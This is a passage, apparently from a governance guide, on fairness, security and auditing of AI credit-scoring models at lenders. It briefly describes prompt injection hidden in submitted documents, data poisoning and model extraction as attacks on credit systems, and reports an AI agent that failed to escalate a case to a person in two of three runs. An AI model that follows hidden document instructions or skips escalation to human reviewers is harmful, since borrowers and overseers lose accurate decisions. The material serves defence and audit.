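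Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first include two companies that help lenders find bias in their models, and they argue that in 1971 the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" to describe effects, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July 2026. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them.

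For now, a test of intention is poorly suited to the example lender's model, because nobody chose the combinations of facts it uses. If one of those combinations heavily penalises a group, a refused applicant has little basis for a claim under the amended Regulation B.

The Fair Housing Act still covers home loans, and some states have their own rules against disparate impact. Several commenters told the CFPB that lenders would still have to examine their policies for such effects, and asked it to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' characteristics to do so. US lenders generally can't ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending, so they infer it from surnames and addresses. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve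 a legitimate aim.

Even so, lenders now have less incentive to test. A lender that finds a ratio of 0.67 and does nothing has created evidence against itself in any state that still recognises the claim. Regulation B gives some protection to self-tests that produce new information, such as sending in mystery shoppers, but not to analysis of existing loan files, which is how anyone would test a scoring model.

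### How the choice of model changes the approval gap

Testing is worthwhile because lenders can choose between models that are similarly accurate but have very different gaps between groups. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the baseline models used sensitive characteristics as inputs. He measured accuracy by the AUC and the gap by the approval ratio for a disadvantaged group defined by ethnic and social background. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

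| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower than without it | 0.85 |

A committee that saw only the AUC column would pick the neural network, which has the widest gap in the table. But among people who would have repaid, even the simple model approved the disadvantaged group at a rate 16.5 percentage points lower, so differences in repayment can't explain the whole gap.

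In adversarial debiasing, a second program tries to guess an applicant's group from the model's output, and training penalises the model whenever the guess succeeds. Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts:

Weight = (group's share of loans × outcome's share of loans) / share of loans with both

Suppose a group took out 20% of past loans, and 25% of its loans defaulted, compared with 15% of all loans. The group's defaulted loans make up 5% of all loans, but would make up 3% if default were unrelated to group membership. Each of these defaulted loans therefore gets a weight of 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.6. The model then learns from weighted records in which the group has the same 15% default rate as everyone else.

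If the past defaults partly reflect worse treatment, for instance because the group paid higher interest, this may correct a distortion. If they reflect real differences in risk, the model's PDs for the group will be too low, and the lender will no longer break even on loans at its break-even cut-off. This error would not show up in the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume, but his results support this only for ranking applicants at one lender.

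The results are less informative about whether a lender could use the predicted probabilities without adjustment. The logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and predicting 15.2% for every applicant would give about 0.129. The model may have scored worse than that because training gave defaults extra weight, as in the doubled-default example, or because the test data had a higher share of defaults than the full set.

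An American compliance team would also need a lawyer's view on the remedies. Reweighing and adversarial debiasing both use group membership in training, although the finished model does not take it as an input. The CFPB's commentary bars scoring systems from using any protected characteristic except age as a variable, and a challenger might argue that these methods use one indirectly. It seems safer to train several ordinary models, measure the gap for each, and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predict about equally well. But compliance can do that only if it sees the candidates before the credit risk team chooses one.

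### Apple Card and Earnest

The suspicion of bias that led to the Apple Card inquiry turned out to be largely a problem of explanation. In November 2019 a software entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

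The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or by disparate impact. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but the bank judged each spouse separately, and someone who had mostly used a partner's cards could have a much thinner credit record. The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. A prompt and specific explanation might have spared the bank much of the trouble, though it would not have settled whether lenders should judge spouses separately.

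The Massachusetts attorney general alleged failures in both explanation and testing at Earnest Operations, a student loan company. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. A model trained that way predicts what an underwriter would have decided, which may differ from whether the borrower will repay.

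One input to Earnest's model was the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate among borrowers from a particular college. According to the Massachusetts attorney general's office, it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms on one product. The rate may well have predicted defaults, but it describes an applicant's former classmates, and the applicant cannot change it. Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused people because of their immigration status, and it allegedly sent inaccurate adverse action notices. Investigators also examined manual underwriting and alleged that overrides lacked proper oversight, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*.

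These remain allegations, because the two sides settled and no court ruled on whether Earnest had broken the law. The settlement was an assurance of discontinuance, a written promise to stop certain practices that takes the place of a court order. Earnest agreed to drop the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule, set up a detailed governance structure, write policies for its use of AI and report regularly to the attorney general.

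The settlement came a year before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. The attorney general had relied on both ECOA and the state's consumer protection act. A disparate-impact claim under ECOA would now be much harder for her to make, but one under the state act does not depend on the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Her claim that the notices were inaccurate would be as strong as before under either law.

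### Explanation and human review in Europe

In the EU, an applicant's right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. *SCHUFA* established when a credit score counts as an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that it left open how much the person may learn about the decision. The Court of Justice answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), case C-203/22.

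A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this account did not match the profile behind the refusal. An expert appointed by the court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year of other people's scores for comparison.

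The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the firm used and how. The court ruled that a formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that the complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining. The CFPB took a similar position in the circular it later withdrew.

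The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For the example applicant, the lender could write: "With average card balances, your estimated risk would have been 10% and we would have approved the loan." This avoids the dispute over baselines and gives him something he can act on. But the lender still has to choose which facts to vary, and it could choose ones that make the model look good.

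Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a firm may not decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding the disputed information. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's case by case. An Austrian provision that generally ruled out access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this requirement. A compliance team that buys scores from outside should therefore make sure its contract lets it obtain this information, because a regulator may ask for it.

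The new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, goes further for consumer loans. National laws implementing it have applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic and risks, a chance to give his view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell him that it used automated processing and how he can contest the result.

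The directive applies when an assessment "involves" automated processing, so it covers the applicant at 18% whether or not the decision was fully automated. Article 22 of the GDPR may not protect him, because it is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. As with any referral, though, the review helps him only if it produces new information, such as a letter from the second hospital about his night shifts.

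Lenders will need staff to review refusals. The example lender's software refuses about 200 people a day. If one in ten asks for a review and each review takes half an hour, the four reviewers will spend 10 of their 28 daily hours on reviews, leaving 5.4 minutes for each ordinary referral instead of 8.4.

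## Security teams: data, access and outside suppliers

The example applicant is the nurse with a permanent job and night shifts at a second hospital. His income is fairly steady, but if the underwriter refuses him, the letter he receives will list irregular deposits among the reasons. A month ago the lender's software would have counted his pay from both jobs as wages. It no longer does because of an update at a company he has probably never heard of.

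### A salary paid in two parts

The lender buys its data on applicants' bank accounts from a supplier. With the applicant's consent, the supplier collects his transactions and labels each one, for example as wages, rent or a transfer. In the update, the supplier began labeling only the largest regular payment each month as wages and the others as transfers. This probably made the labels more accurate for people who move money between their own accounts. But it also meant that the nurse's night-shift pay was labeled as a transfer, so the model received a higher figure for irregular deposits.

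With the old labels, the model would have given him a PD of 14%. Night-shift pay varies, so he would not have reached the 12% of a similar applicant with average deposits. The lender would have expected to earn 192 on his loan, but at 18% it expects to lose 96. The software refers him to an underwriter either way, but she now starts from a figure above the 16.7% break-even. Someone whose correct PD is 16% fares worse. If the update raises his odds of default by the same proportion, he scores 20.4% and the software refuses him without anyone reading his bank statements.

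Nobody broke a security rule. The supplier was entitled to improve its labels, and the data arrived on time, encrypted, in the usual format and from the right sender.

The credit risk team could also miss the problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily applicants are paid in two parts, and the share of applicants flagged for irregular deposits rises from 10% to 15%. The population stability index for that input is only 0.023, far below the 0.1 at which analysts usually start to worry. A daily count of flags works much better, because the lender normally sees about 100 a day, give or take ten, and 150 would stand out on the first day. But someone has to keep that count and know whom to phone at the supplier.

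### Changing a decision without opening the file

Security specialists usually describe their work as protecting confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), availability (the systems run) and integrity (nobody alters data or software without authority). When staff decided loans from paper files, a clerk who altered a file affected one loan, but one alteration at the example lender can affect 1,000 applications a day.

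This can also happen outside the supplier's labels. A programmer can change how the software calculates an input, such as the months since the last missed payment. Whoever releases new versions of the model can release the wrong one. An employee can change the upper cut-off from 20% to 17%, which would turn the nurse's referral into an automatic refusal.

In the corporate loan, the language model that drafts the credit memo works from a prompt, a set of standing written instructions. If one line of the prompt asks for the machine-tool maker's debt both with and without unusual costs, deleting that line hides the covenant breach from the committee. Permissions also matter, because a tool that may enter a rating in the bank's records, rather than only suggest one, takes over part of the analyst's job. The OCC's framework for examiners covers this risk, and the National Law Review notes that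 a manipulated AI agent with excessive permissions could cause significant financial harm.

Security staff typically approve access and software changes, but they can't be expected to know what a change does to a PD. A request to "update transaction categories" looks routine, and the analysts who could work out its effect may never see it. A sensible rule would require approval from whoever owns the cut-offs before anyone changes a data feed, an input, a model version, a cut-off or a credit prompt, and would prevent people from releasing their own changes. Banks already apply the second part of this rule to lending, where the person who approves a loan can't also pay it out.

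### Attack, change or outage

The same wrong score can come from three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Who is likely to notice | Who repairs the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | An intruder alters application data, or an applicant sends a forged payslip | Security staff for the intruder, fraud analysts for the payslip | Information security, with the fraud team |
| Authorised change with an unforeseen effect | The supplier relabels the nurse's pay | Credit risk analysts or an underwriter | The supplier, or the team that made the change |
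| Outage with a fallback rule | The account data stops arriving and the software fills the gap | Technology staff for the outage, possibly nobody for the rule | Technology staff for the feed, the owner of the cut-offs for the rule |

An attacker can target a credit system without breaking in, by submitting a forged or edited document through the usual channels, so access logs won't show anything unusual. Documents can also contain instructions that a person wouldn't notice but a language model may follow, a technique called prompt injection. The OCC lists it alongside data poisoning (corrupting the records a model learns from) and model extraction (working out how a model behaves by sending it queries).

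A lender can limit the damage by comparing important figures with a source the applicant doesn't control, such as payroll records or accounts filed with a public registry. It can also prevent the document-reading tool from changing ratings or approving payments. No filter is likely to catch every hidden instruction, so limiting what the tool can do is probably more reliable than filtering.

When an authorised change goes wrong, the security team has no intruder to find, and the underwriters may notice the fault first. If a fifth of the 50 applicants affected each day land in the referral band, each of the four reviewers sees two or three of them a day. A reviewer may correctly override the score each time without looking further, because each case seems like a small oddity. If all four recorded the reason as "second wage labelled as transfer", their records would expose the fault within a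 week.

Technology staff notice an outage within minutes, but a fallback rule can keep making decisions long afterwards. If a programmer told the software to treat missing income data as zero, everyone who applies during the outage appears to have no regular pay. Referring every case to a person instead would cut the four reviewers' time per case from 8.4 minutes to 1.7.

The lender might instead go back to its old scorecard. The scorecard would also give the nurse a PD of 18%, but because of his one missed payment. If the letter software still took its reasons from the tree model, his letter would cite irregular deposits, which the scorecard does not use. A fallback rule is therefore a credit policy, and the people who approve the ordinary cut-offs should approve it before an outage.

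After six weeks, the relabelling would have affected about 2,100 applicants. The supplier might restore the old label in an afternoon, but the lender would still need to rescore those applicants and write to anyone it had wrongly refused. Some of them would already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price. The lender could rescore applicants only if it had kept the original transactions as well as the labels. The head of consumer lending would be responsible for this work, whichever fault caused the problem, because she answers for the loans.

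### Equifax's wrong scores in 2022

A faulty software change led to wrong scores across the US credit market in the spring of 2022. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, changed the code on its Online Model Server on 17 March. Some scoring models then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into the live system.

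Suppose the fixed date was three months old. A payment missed 26 months ago would count as only 23 months old, and a model that treats the past two years more severely would lower the score. The record itself would still be correct. Equifax (2022) stressed in an August statement that the information in credit reports had not changed. This did not help applicants, because anyone who checked their report would have found nothing to dispute.

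Equifax began investigating the fault on 22 March, partly fixed it on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). The faulty code stayed in use for more than two weeks after the investigation began.

The CFPB reports that, according to Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax had earlier said that just under 300,000 scores shifted by 25 points or more. That earlier figure probably includes scores that rose, since Money's *Credit Score Snafu* cites a Wall Street Journal report of errors in both directions.

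Errors of this size can easily change a decision. On the example lender's old scorecard, 20 points double the odds, so losing 25 points would raise an applicant's PD from 10% to 20.9% and turn an automatic approval into an automatic refusal. A score 25 points too high would do the reverse. The lender would then carry a bad risk, and the borrower would have no reason to complain about the error.

In June 2022, Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, told its clients that about 12% of Equifax's scores from 17 March to 6 April might have been wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. A lender that bought 1,000 scores a day during that period would have had about 2,500 suspect scores to review. Building its own model wouldn't have protected the lender, because Equifax also sold some incorrect attributes,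 the facts about a borrower that lenders feed into such models.

The lenders also learned about the fault late. Equifax's chief executive told investors in June that the company had been working with customers on the effects for "five or six weeks", which suggests the discussions began in late April or May. By then lenders had probably sent most of the refusal letters, since US law gives them 30 days to do so.

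Equifax advised people who thought they were affected by the error to contact their lender. This was reasonable, because only the lender could change the decision, but it divided the work of putting things right. Equifax could tell which scores were wrong and the lenders knew what they had decided, but most applicants knew neither. In Pennsylvania, where about 51,000 people had received lower scores, Equifax agreed to keep reimbursing lenders that asked by the end of 2024. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*, Michelle Henry, the attorney general at the time, said she hoped the settlement would lead more lenders and insurers to refund overpayments. So two years after the error, some customers were still waiting for their lender to act.

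The penalties came later still:

| Who brought the case | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | March 2024 | $485,000 |
| New York, for about 76,000 residents | January 2025 | $725,000 |
| CFPB | January 2025 | $15 million |
| Consumers, in a class action | Preliminary approval in August 2026 | $100 million |

The New York figures come from Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). Most of the CFPB's case concerned Equifax's handling of consumers' disputes, so the $15 million is a poor measure of how seriously the agency took the wrong scores. A judge will consider final approval of the class settlement on 22 January 2027. The settlement may cover about four million people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). If everyone claimed, each person would get $25 before legal costs. Equifax denies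 wrongdoing in the class action, as it did in Pennsylvania.

In Pennsylvania, Equifax also promised to review the development and testing of technology changes before releasing them, and to teach developers to keep test systems separate from live ones. But the review promise covers only changes that the company can reasonably expect to harm scores, and the people who released the code in March 2022 presumably didn't expect it to do so. A better safeguard is to test every change on the scoring server, including those that seem unrelated to scoring, by running it on invented borrowers whose correct scores are known.

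### What a lender keeps when it buys a score

A lender that buys a score from a supplier keeps its duties to applicants and supervisors, though it can make the supplier promise compensation for mistakes. In joint guidance on third parties in June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told US banks that using a supplier does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance covers planning, background checks, the contract, monitoring and the end of the relationship. The agencies want closer attention where the supplier supports a critical activity.

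In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other regulated financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys technology services, which under DORA include data services, remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. It must keep a register of its contracts for these services, and it must test and approve changes to its own systems. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a way to leave.

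The supplier must warn the firm about developments that could seriously affect the supplier's ability to deliver the agreed service. This duty might not cover the nurse's case, because the supplier delivered every record on time. A lender that wants to be told about new labels has to ask for that in the contract.

American mortgage lenders face more specific terms from the companies that buy their loans. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced requirements for AI and machine learning that took effect on 3 March 2026. A lender that ignores them risks losing a buyer for its mortgages. According to HousingWire, the requirements also apply to AI inside suppliers' tools, such as software for reading documents or detecting fraud.

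According to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* (2026), lenders must check their systems for specific threats, monitor performance and bias, and separate duties to prevent conflicts of interest. They must also arrange regular internal and external audits against named security standards and have senior management approve their AI policies. Freddie Mac extended similar duties to loans on apartment buildings, effective July 2026. Its *Multifamily Seller/Servicer Guide Bulletin M2026-2* (2026) includes data poisoning among the threats to check for. A separate update in the bulletin covers keeping development systems apart from live ones, the precaution that failed at Equifax.

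Fannie Mae, the other large buyer of US mortgages, followed in August 2026 with looser rules. Its *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders to govern their suppliers' and subcontractors' AI with rules "no less protective" than those for their own AI. Lenders must also tell Fannie Mae on request which AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

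Cooley points out that lenders must compensate Freddie Mac for losses that arise from their use of AI. Fannie Mae's letter doesn't include this requirement, which is the largest difference between the two companies' rules. Suppose a supplier's faulty income tool costs Freddie Mac $400,000, and the supplier's contract with the lender caps its liability at $50,000. The lender pays the other $350,000, although it never saw the code. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get a higher cap.

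These rules push lenders to collect security certificates from suppliers, which are useful but easy to overrate. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-13* (2025) requires lenders to make sure certain suppliers maintain SOC 2 Type 2 compliance. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor reports whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The nurse's data supplier could have a clean report, since it approved and released its new labels as its own rules required. The auditor would have had no reason to ask how those labels affected PDs at one of the supplier's customers.

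### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and offers it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals count as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The main ones are:

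| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Manages the quality of training and test data | Makes sure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls the data |
| Instructions | Writes technical documentation and instructions for use | Follows the instructions |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Appoints people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
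| Security | Makes the system resistant to errors and attacks, including data poisoning | Monitors the system and reports serious incidents |
| Affected people | Builds the system so that deployers can interpret its output | Assesses the effect on people's rights before first use, and tells applicants that it uses the system |

A lender that buys scores from a credit bureau would usually be the deployer, with the bureau as the provider. The example lender built its own model and uses it under its own name, so it has both sets of duties. A lender can also become a provider without meaning to, if it puts its own name on a bought system or substantially modifies it. The provider's duties then pass to the lender, although the original provider must generally cooperate and supply information.

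The division works less well for the account-data supplier, which sells labelled transactions and no credit model. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply components or services for it, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. A feed of labelled transactions arguably counts as such a service. As deployer, the lender is also responsible for its input data "to the extent" that it controls that data. The lender chose the supplier and decided how to turn labels into an income figure, but it had no say in the labelling. A court might reasonably decide either way on whether that amounts to control.

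The 8 million corporate loan lies outside these high-risk duties, because the category covers only the creditworthiness of individuals.

### Hidden code, silent updates and suppliers' suppliers

Suppliers rarely let customers read their code. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies accept this in SR 26-2 but still recommend that banks validate and monitor the models they buy. The Bank of England and FCA survey found that many UK firms rely on suppliers' assurances for the most important systems they buy. In National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*, Joe Sorbello, who oversees an underwriting platform at the software firm Lender Toolkit, said of data security that "a lot of the lenders really rely on us."

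DeLeon warns in *AI Is Already Influencing Your Loan Decisions. Is Your Governance Keeping Up?* that a supplier may be running a materially different model six months after passing a lender's checks, and that contracts often don't require suppliers to announce such changes. DeLeon writes for a company that sells software for managing suppliers and gives no figures on how often contracts omit this requirement, but the warning is still sound. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* (2026) similarly suggests that lenders revisit their contracts to find out how suppliers update their systems and test for risks.

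A clause promising notice of "material changes" would let the supplier decide what is material, and it may have thought the new labels trivial. The lender could instead ask for notice of any change in what a field means, plus two weeks in which the supplier sends both old and new labels. At 1,000 applications a day, the lender would have 14,000 comparisons and could count how many people the new labels would move across a cut-off, without needing the code.

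Between announced updates, it can send the supplier a few hundred invented accounts every day and compare the results with the previous day's. One account should belong to somebody with two employers. This test would probably have caught the relabelling on the first morning. However, it shows only that something has changed, not why, and it can't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

The supplier may depend on other companies, for example by using another company's language model to label unusual transactions. If that company releases a new version, the labels can shift even though the supplier has made no change of its own to announce. For critical services, EU rules that supplement DORA require suppliers to tell financial firms about material changes in subcontracting, so that the firms can object. A new version from the same subcontractor may not count as a material change. The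 lender's contract would have to require the supplier to pass on any notices it receives, but this wouldn't cover changes the supplier isn't told about.

Shared suppliers also make it harder for an applicant to avoid an error by applying elsewhere. If the nurse tries another lender that buys the same labels, that lender may also treat his night-shift pay as a transfer. US mortgage lenders have a partial defence against a faulty credit score, because they usually collect scores from three bureaus and use the middle one. The example lender can't compare account labels in this way, because it buys them from a single company.

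## Internal audit: reconstructing how a decision was made

Suppose the underwriter refuses the nurse, who complains a year later that his income was steady all along. The lender's internal auditors add his case to a review of consumer lending. By then the supplier has restored the old labels, the credit risk team has retrained the model twice, and the underwriter works for another bank.

The profession's rulebook, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), describes internal auditors' main product as assurance, a statement based on comparison with set criteria that raises confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and controls. One criterion in this case might be that every refusal letter gives the true principal reasons. The auditors would check whether the lender has a control to ensure this, and whether it worked in his case. They don't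 decide whether he should have had the loan.

Internal auditors don't repeat the model's validation. US supervisors' 2011 model guidance, since replaced, told them to judge whether model risk management was effective, not to duplicate it. If a validator tests whether 18 of every 100 borrowers with a predicted default risk of 18% do default, the auditor checks whether the validator ran that test before launch and whether anybody acted on the result.

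### The record of one refusal

The auditor needs the decision record, which is the stored inputs, model version, score, rule, human action and reasons for one decision. For the nurse it would look like this:

| Field | Content | Team that usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Application form, credit bureau report, bank transactions with their labels | Origination for the form, technology staff for the data feeds |
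| Data source and version | Account-data supplier, with the labels in use that day | Information security, in its change records |
| Model version | The program and settings that ran that day | Credit risk developers |
| Score | 18% | Credit risk |
| Cut-offs | 12% and 20%, with the date and name of the approver | Senior management for the minutes, technology staff for the values in the live software |
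| Reviewer | The underwriter's name, her limit, what she read and for how long | Credit risk |
| Override | None, since the refusal agreed with the score | Credit risk |
| Reasons sent | The letter, and the baseline used to choose its reasons | Compliance |

These teams need to file their parts under one application number, or the auditor may never put them together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test of this with 44 records from AI agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were sorted by stage of work and linked to each other, a language model playing the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for and replayed all 44 decisions. With the same files unsorted, it found 43% of the evidence and replayed none of the decisions. A human auditor might do better with unsorted files by phoning colleagues, if they still work there.

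Some records have to come from outside the lender. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and sorted the records by who must produce them. The company that makes a model describes its design and tests. Whoever builds an application on the model logs the version, instructions and settings behind each output. The organisation that uses the application keeps reviewers' decisions and incident reports. Gaps in the maker's description and in the lender's incident reports have different causes, and different people must fix them.

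The review also warns that documentation shows what developers intended, while the running system may have changed since. The supplier's description of its "wages" label could be sensible even though the system labelled the nurse's night-shift pay as a transfer. An auditor would find that error only in the labelled transactions from that day.

The lender must also keep the record long enough. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. The EU AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although banks must also follow the record-keeping rules in financial services law. Six months would be too short for the nurse's complaint, and neither period covers the three years in which this lender's loans can default.

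### Replaying a score

The tree model is a fixed program, so the auditor can replay the decision. She loads the version that ran that day, enters the stored inputs and checks that the PD comes to 18%. If it doesn't, somebody stored the wrong version or inputs, or the live software did something that nobody recorded.

Auditors need the version of the model that was used for the original decision, because the current version may decide the same case differently. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, fitted a simple credit model with five inputs to 5,808 past cases, then refitted it to 7,745 with the same code and cut-offs. On 1,937 other cases, the two versions had almost identical AUCs, 0.7901 and 0.7899, but 23 applicants got a different decision. One of them scored 55.8% under the old version, just above the 55% cut-off, and was refused. Under the new version, he scored 54.9%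 and was referred.

An auditor who had only the new version could not reproduce that refusal, and the reasons that version gave would not explain it. With the old version, Han got the same score every time. He could also change one factor at a time and confirm that the stated reasons had mattered.

All 23 applicants started within about 1.6 percentage points of a cut-off, and their scores changed no more than other people's. At the example lender, the same share would be about 12 applicants a day whose decision depends on which version the lender happens to run. Keeping an old version is inexpensive, so a lender has little excuse not to.

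Even a perfect replay can miss the nurse's problem. If the lender stored only the finished input, which rated irregular deposits as "high", the old model will return 18% and nothing will seem wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues make the general point that a log records how a system produced an output but does not establish that the output was correct. The auditor also needs the original transactions, so that she can apply the earlier labels, get 14% and see that the label update made the difference.

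### Re-running a language model

The memo for the 8 million loan is harder to reconstruct, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Developers can limit this with a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Han ran 32 invented financial cases again and again to see whether the verdicts held:

| Model | Control over randomness | Runs that gave the case's usual verdict |
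|---|---|---|
| Small model on a local computer | Temperature zero | 320 of 320 |
| Commercial model on its maker's servers | Temperature zero, dated version | 319 of 320 |
| Newer commercial model from the same maker | The maker no longer accepts a temperature setting | 959 of 960 |

The single change in the last row turned a clear credit approval into a referral, with a defensible reason. Han treats these as counterexamples, since one odd run can't establish a rate, but they show that a bank can't promise an exact re-run. New releases matter more. One commercial model had four releases in 185 days, and by the third, about 9% of results no longer matched the original.

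An AI agent can also reach the same verdict through different steps. In one case from *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an agent examined an invented trade with a negative price in three separate runs. It quarantined the trade each time, but called a simulated tool for escalating the case to a person only in the first run. An auditor who compared only the verdicts would have concluded that the agent was consistent, and missed that it didn't escalate the case in the other two runs.

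Re-running the tool tests how consistent its output is. Auditors can establish what the credit committee read only if the bank kept the memo itself, along with the accounts and prompt behind it, the model's version and settings, and a record of each step the tool took.

Consistent output also doesn't prove that a model's decisions are good. Han gave 32 real credit applications to a small language model with the temperature set to zero. Its output was identical on every repeated run, but it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that his older credit model had refused.

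### Why a sample of files can miss the fault

Auditors traditionally draw a sample of closed files and compare each one with the lender's policy. This works well for mistakes that people make one at a time. If underwriters leave the reason blank in 5% of files, a random sample of 60 will very probably include at least one:

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

An auditor checking files this way would miss the error in the model whose developer counted every past default twice, which made the software refuse many good applicants. In all 60 files, the score matches the model, the decision matches the cut-off and the letter matches the score. Checking 60,000 files would not reveal the error either, because the auditor would be comparing each one with a model that contains it.

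A sample from the weeks after the relabelling would include about three people paid in two parts. Each file would show an applicant with irregular deposits and a score consistent with those deposits. If the auditor sampled only loans on the lender's books, she would not see any applicants it had refused.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises banks and insurers, reviewed a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. It found them relying on samples taken at a single point in time, according to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures*. APRA called such methods "ill-suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". The example lender's tree model doesn't learn between versions, but it can drift, so the criticism still applies.

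Three other tests would do better. The table shows whether each would expose a fault:

| Test | Nurse's pay relabelled | Defaults counted twice in training | Upper cut-off changed from 20% to 17% without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay all decisions with the approved model and cut-offs | Only from the original transactions | No | Yes |
| Compare the distribution of inputs month by month | Yes | No | No |
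| Trace each change from team to team | Yes | Yes, if the training code survives | Yes, if the software logged the change |

A computer can replay a year's 250,000 or so decisions, so the auditor does not need to sample them. Comparing their inputs would show the jump in irregular deposits and roughly when it happened. She could then check the records from around that date, including the supplier's release notes, the security team's approval of the change, credit risk's monitoring reports and the underwriters' comments.

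The doubled defaults would also show up in the validator's comparison of predicted and actual defaults, so the auditor should ask for that comparison. Without it, she has to read the training code and check whether the committee's papers mention the weights.

Tracing a change is slow, and it involves checks that many firms run separately. APRA found that assurance was often fragmented, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026). APRA expects firms to join up their checks on cyber security, data, model performance, privacy and the treatment of customers.

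### Whether a model is easier to examine than a person

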